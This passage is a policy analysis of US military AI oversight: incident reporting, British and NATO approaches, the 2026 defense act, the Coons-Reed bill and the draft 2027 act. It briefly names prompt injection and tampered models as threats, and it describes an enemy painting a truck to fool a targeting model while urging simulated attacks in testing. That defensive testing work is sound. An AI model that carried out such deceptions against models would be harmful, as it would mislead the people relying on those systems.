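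Shared incident reports can reveal faults too rare for any one unit to recognize. Suppose a tool fails dangerously once in 2,000 uses, and 40 units each use it 100 times a month. A single unit would see a failure about once every 20 months and might blame bad luck, but the 40 units together would see about two a month.

For decades, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and controllers, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that someone reports promptly. Soldiers who were using a forbidden tool when it failed would need similar protection, or they would say nothing. Secrecy is a harder problem for the military than for airlines, because a classified database helps only the people who have permission to read it.

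### What Britain and NATO do

Britain's Ministry of Defence made it clearer who is responsible for AI when it published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive has each defense organization name a senior officer responsible for how it uses AI, so a British unit that finds an untested tool has someone to report it to, which many American units lack. British forces also have long experience with safety cases, from which assurance cases developed. However, the directive is ministry policy, not law, and a senior officer at a headquarters may know no more than an American service secretary does about which tools junior soldiers have downloaded.

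NATO has shown with rifle ammunition that countries can accept one another's tests. A cartridge design that passes the alliance's tests carries a common mark, and members can fire it from their own weapons. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for an alliance-wide system for testing AI, using a network of test centers in member countries. AI will be harder to certify than ammunition because models change more often than cartridge designs, which can stay the same for decades. A certificate for a model would therefore need a version number and an expiry date. Members would also have to agree on what confidence level a system's recommendation must reach before anyone acts on it, and they currently set different thresholds.

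### What the 2026 defense act requires

Congress has already ordered some of these remedies in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. Four of its sections are most relevant.

Section 1512 required the Pentagon to write a department-wide policy on AI security and governance within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. The policy must cover threats such as prompt injection, tampered models and attacks through suppliers. Section 1513 requires a security framework that extends the existing cybersecurity rules for contractors, also within 180 days, according to Courtney.

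Section 1533 of the act ordered the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to assess AI models and write standards for their performance, testing, security and ethical use. The team's framework is due in June 2027, about 18 months after the act became law. A company that releases a model every two months would release about nine in that time. Section 1534 calls for sandboxes.

As of early December 2026, neither the policy nor the security framework appears to be public, and the team doesn't appear to have been announced. The Pentagon may have met the deadlines internally, so the assessor for a unit that needs a standard now should ask the service's AI or cybersecurity office whether the documents exist.

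The act also leaves security testing separate from performance testing. Courtney points out that neither the act nor the January strategy makes simulated attacks part of operational testing. A targeting model could do well on unfamiliar images and still fail when an enemy paints a pattern on a truck to deceive it. He would require such attacks in testing and record the results on the model card. This is one of the easier remedies to adopt because the testers would already have the model and the images.

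### The Coons-Reed bill

In June 2026 two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would write rules for military AI into law. According to DeSilver's *Senate seeks to expand, restrict AI use with Department of Defense*, it would be the first statutory framework of its kind. The bill would make it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI under rigorous human oversight.

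The bill would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law and extend it. The under secretary for research and engineering would review each autonomous weapon or "artificial intelligence capability" before prototyping or formal development and again before fielding. The second review would check that someone is monitoring for changes in the system's data, surroundings and use. The operational test office would become responsible for the realistic testing that the directive already requires, regardless of how a unit acquired the system. AI-guided drones that a battalion buys for itself could then get that testing too.

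The bill is less clear about software that isn't a weapon. Read literally, it would require an under secretary to review each of the half a million agents on GenAI.mil, which is far too many. But the bill also exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", nearly the same words that let targeting software fall outside the directive. A lawyer could use that exemption to exclude both the agents and Maven from review.

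The bill sorts systems into two levels of risk. A weapon belongs in the upper level if its failure would pose a moderate or high risk to life. Other AI belongs there if it uses protected personal or health data, or if its failure would severely affect its mission. An agent that drafts personnel evaluations would probably qualify because of the data it reads. Software that recommends targets would qualify only if its failure would severely affect the mission, because the criteria for AI that is not itself a weapon don't include danger to civilians. Adding danger to civilians to those criteria would be a simple correction.

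Each approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". A vendor that releases a model every two months would produce 18 versions in that time. The bill requires tests after changes, but much would depend on who decides whether a new version is substantially similar to the old one.

The bill would let the department move faster in some cases. During a conflict, the under secretary could waive an updated legal review, though this waiver wouldn't cover testing. The secretary of defense could also exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors, after finding it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives. Congress's defense committees would have 30 days to object. This is a sensible way to handle the claim that a machine can be safer than a person, because the department has to compare the two.

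### The next defense act

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defense act on June 10, two days after Coons and Reed introduced their bill. The draft's AI sections largely follow that bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). They would require systems that people can supervise, interrupt and control manually, as well as records of the data and logic used to select targets. Investigators could use these records to answer many of the questions they can't answer from a poor log.

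The draft would also put shared incident reporting into practice by creating a central database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Other parts of the draft respond to problems that units already have. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants common rules for security approvals across the services, security standards for AI agents, and a study of whether troops who rely on AI are losing essential skills. The study could show whether a headquarters can still work without its targeting software.

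The weak point is funding, because the draft gives the operational test office new legal duties in the same year that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds. Without enough staff to carry out those duties, the office would have to rely on the services' own testers or approve plans it had hardly read.

The committee also incorporated much of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). The bill would require the operational test office to publish standards for testing the AI in autonomous weapons, including benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together. Published benchmarks would help units that have no test office, but the committee's summary doesn't mention the benchmarks.

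A draft by House lawmakers would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That wording covers target development and the choice of weapons, even if no one calls the software a weapon system.

None of this is law yet. The House passed its version of the act by 216 votes to 212 on July 22. A Senate motion to bring the committee's version to the floor failed despite a 50–46 majority, so negotiators may have to work from the committee's text, as POGO (2026) explained in September. On October 22, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center for American Progress, 2026) was still urging Congress to put robust safeguards in the act. Lawmakers were still arguing over its contents in early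 December.

For frontline users, the negotiators' most important remaining choice may be how to combine the two versions. The Senate's testing rules would be statutory, so the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them, but they may not cover decision-support software. The House text clearly covers that software but calls only for guidelines, which the Pentagon would write and the board could probably waive.
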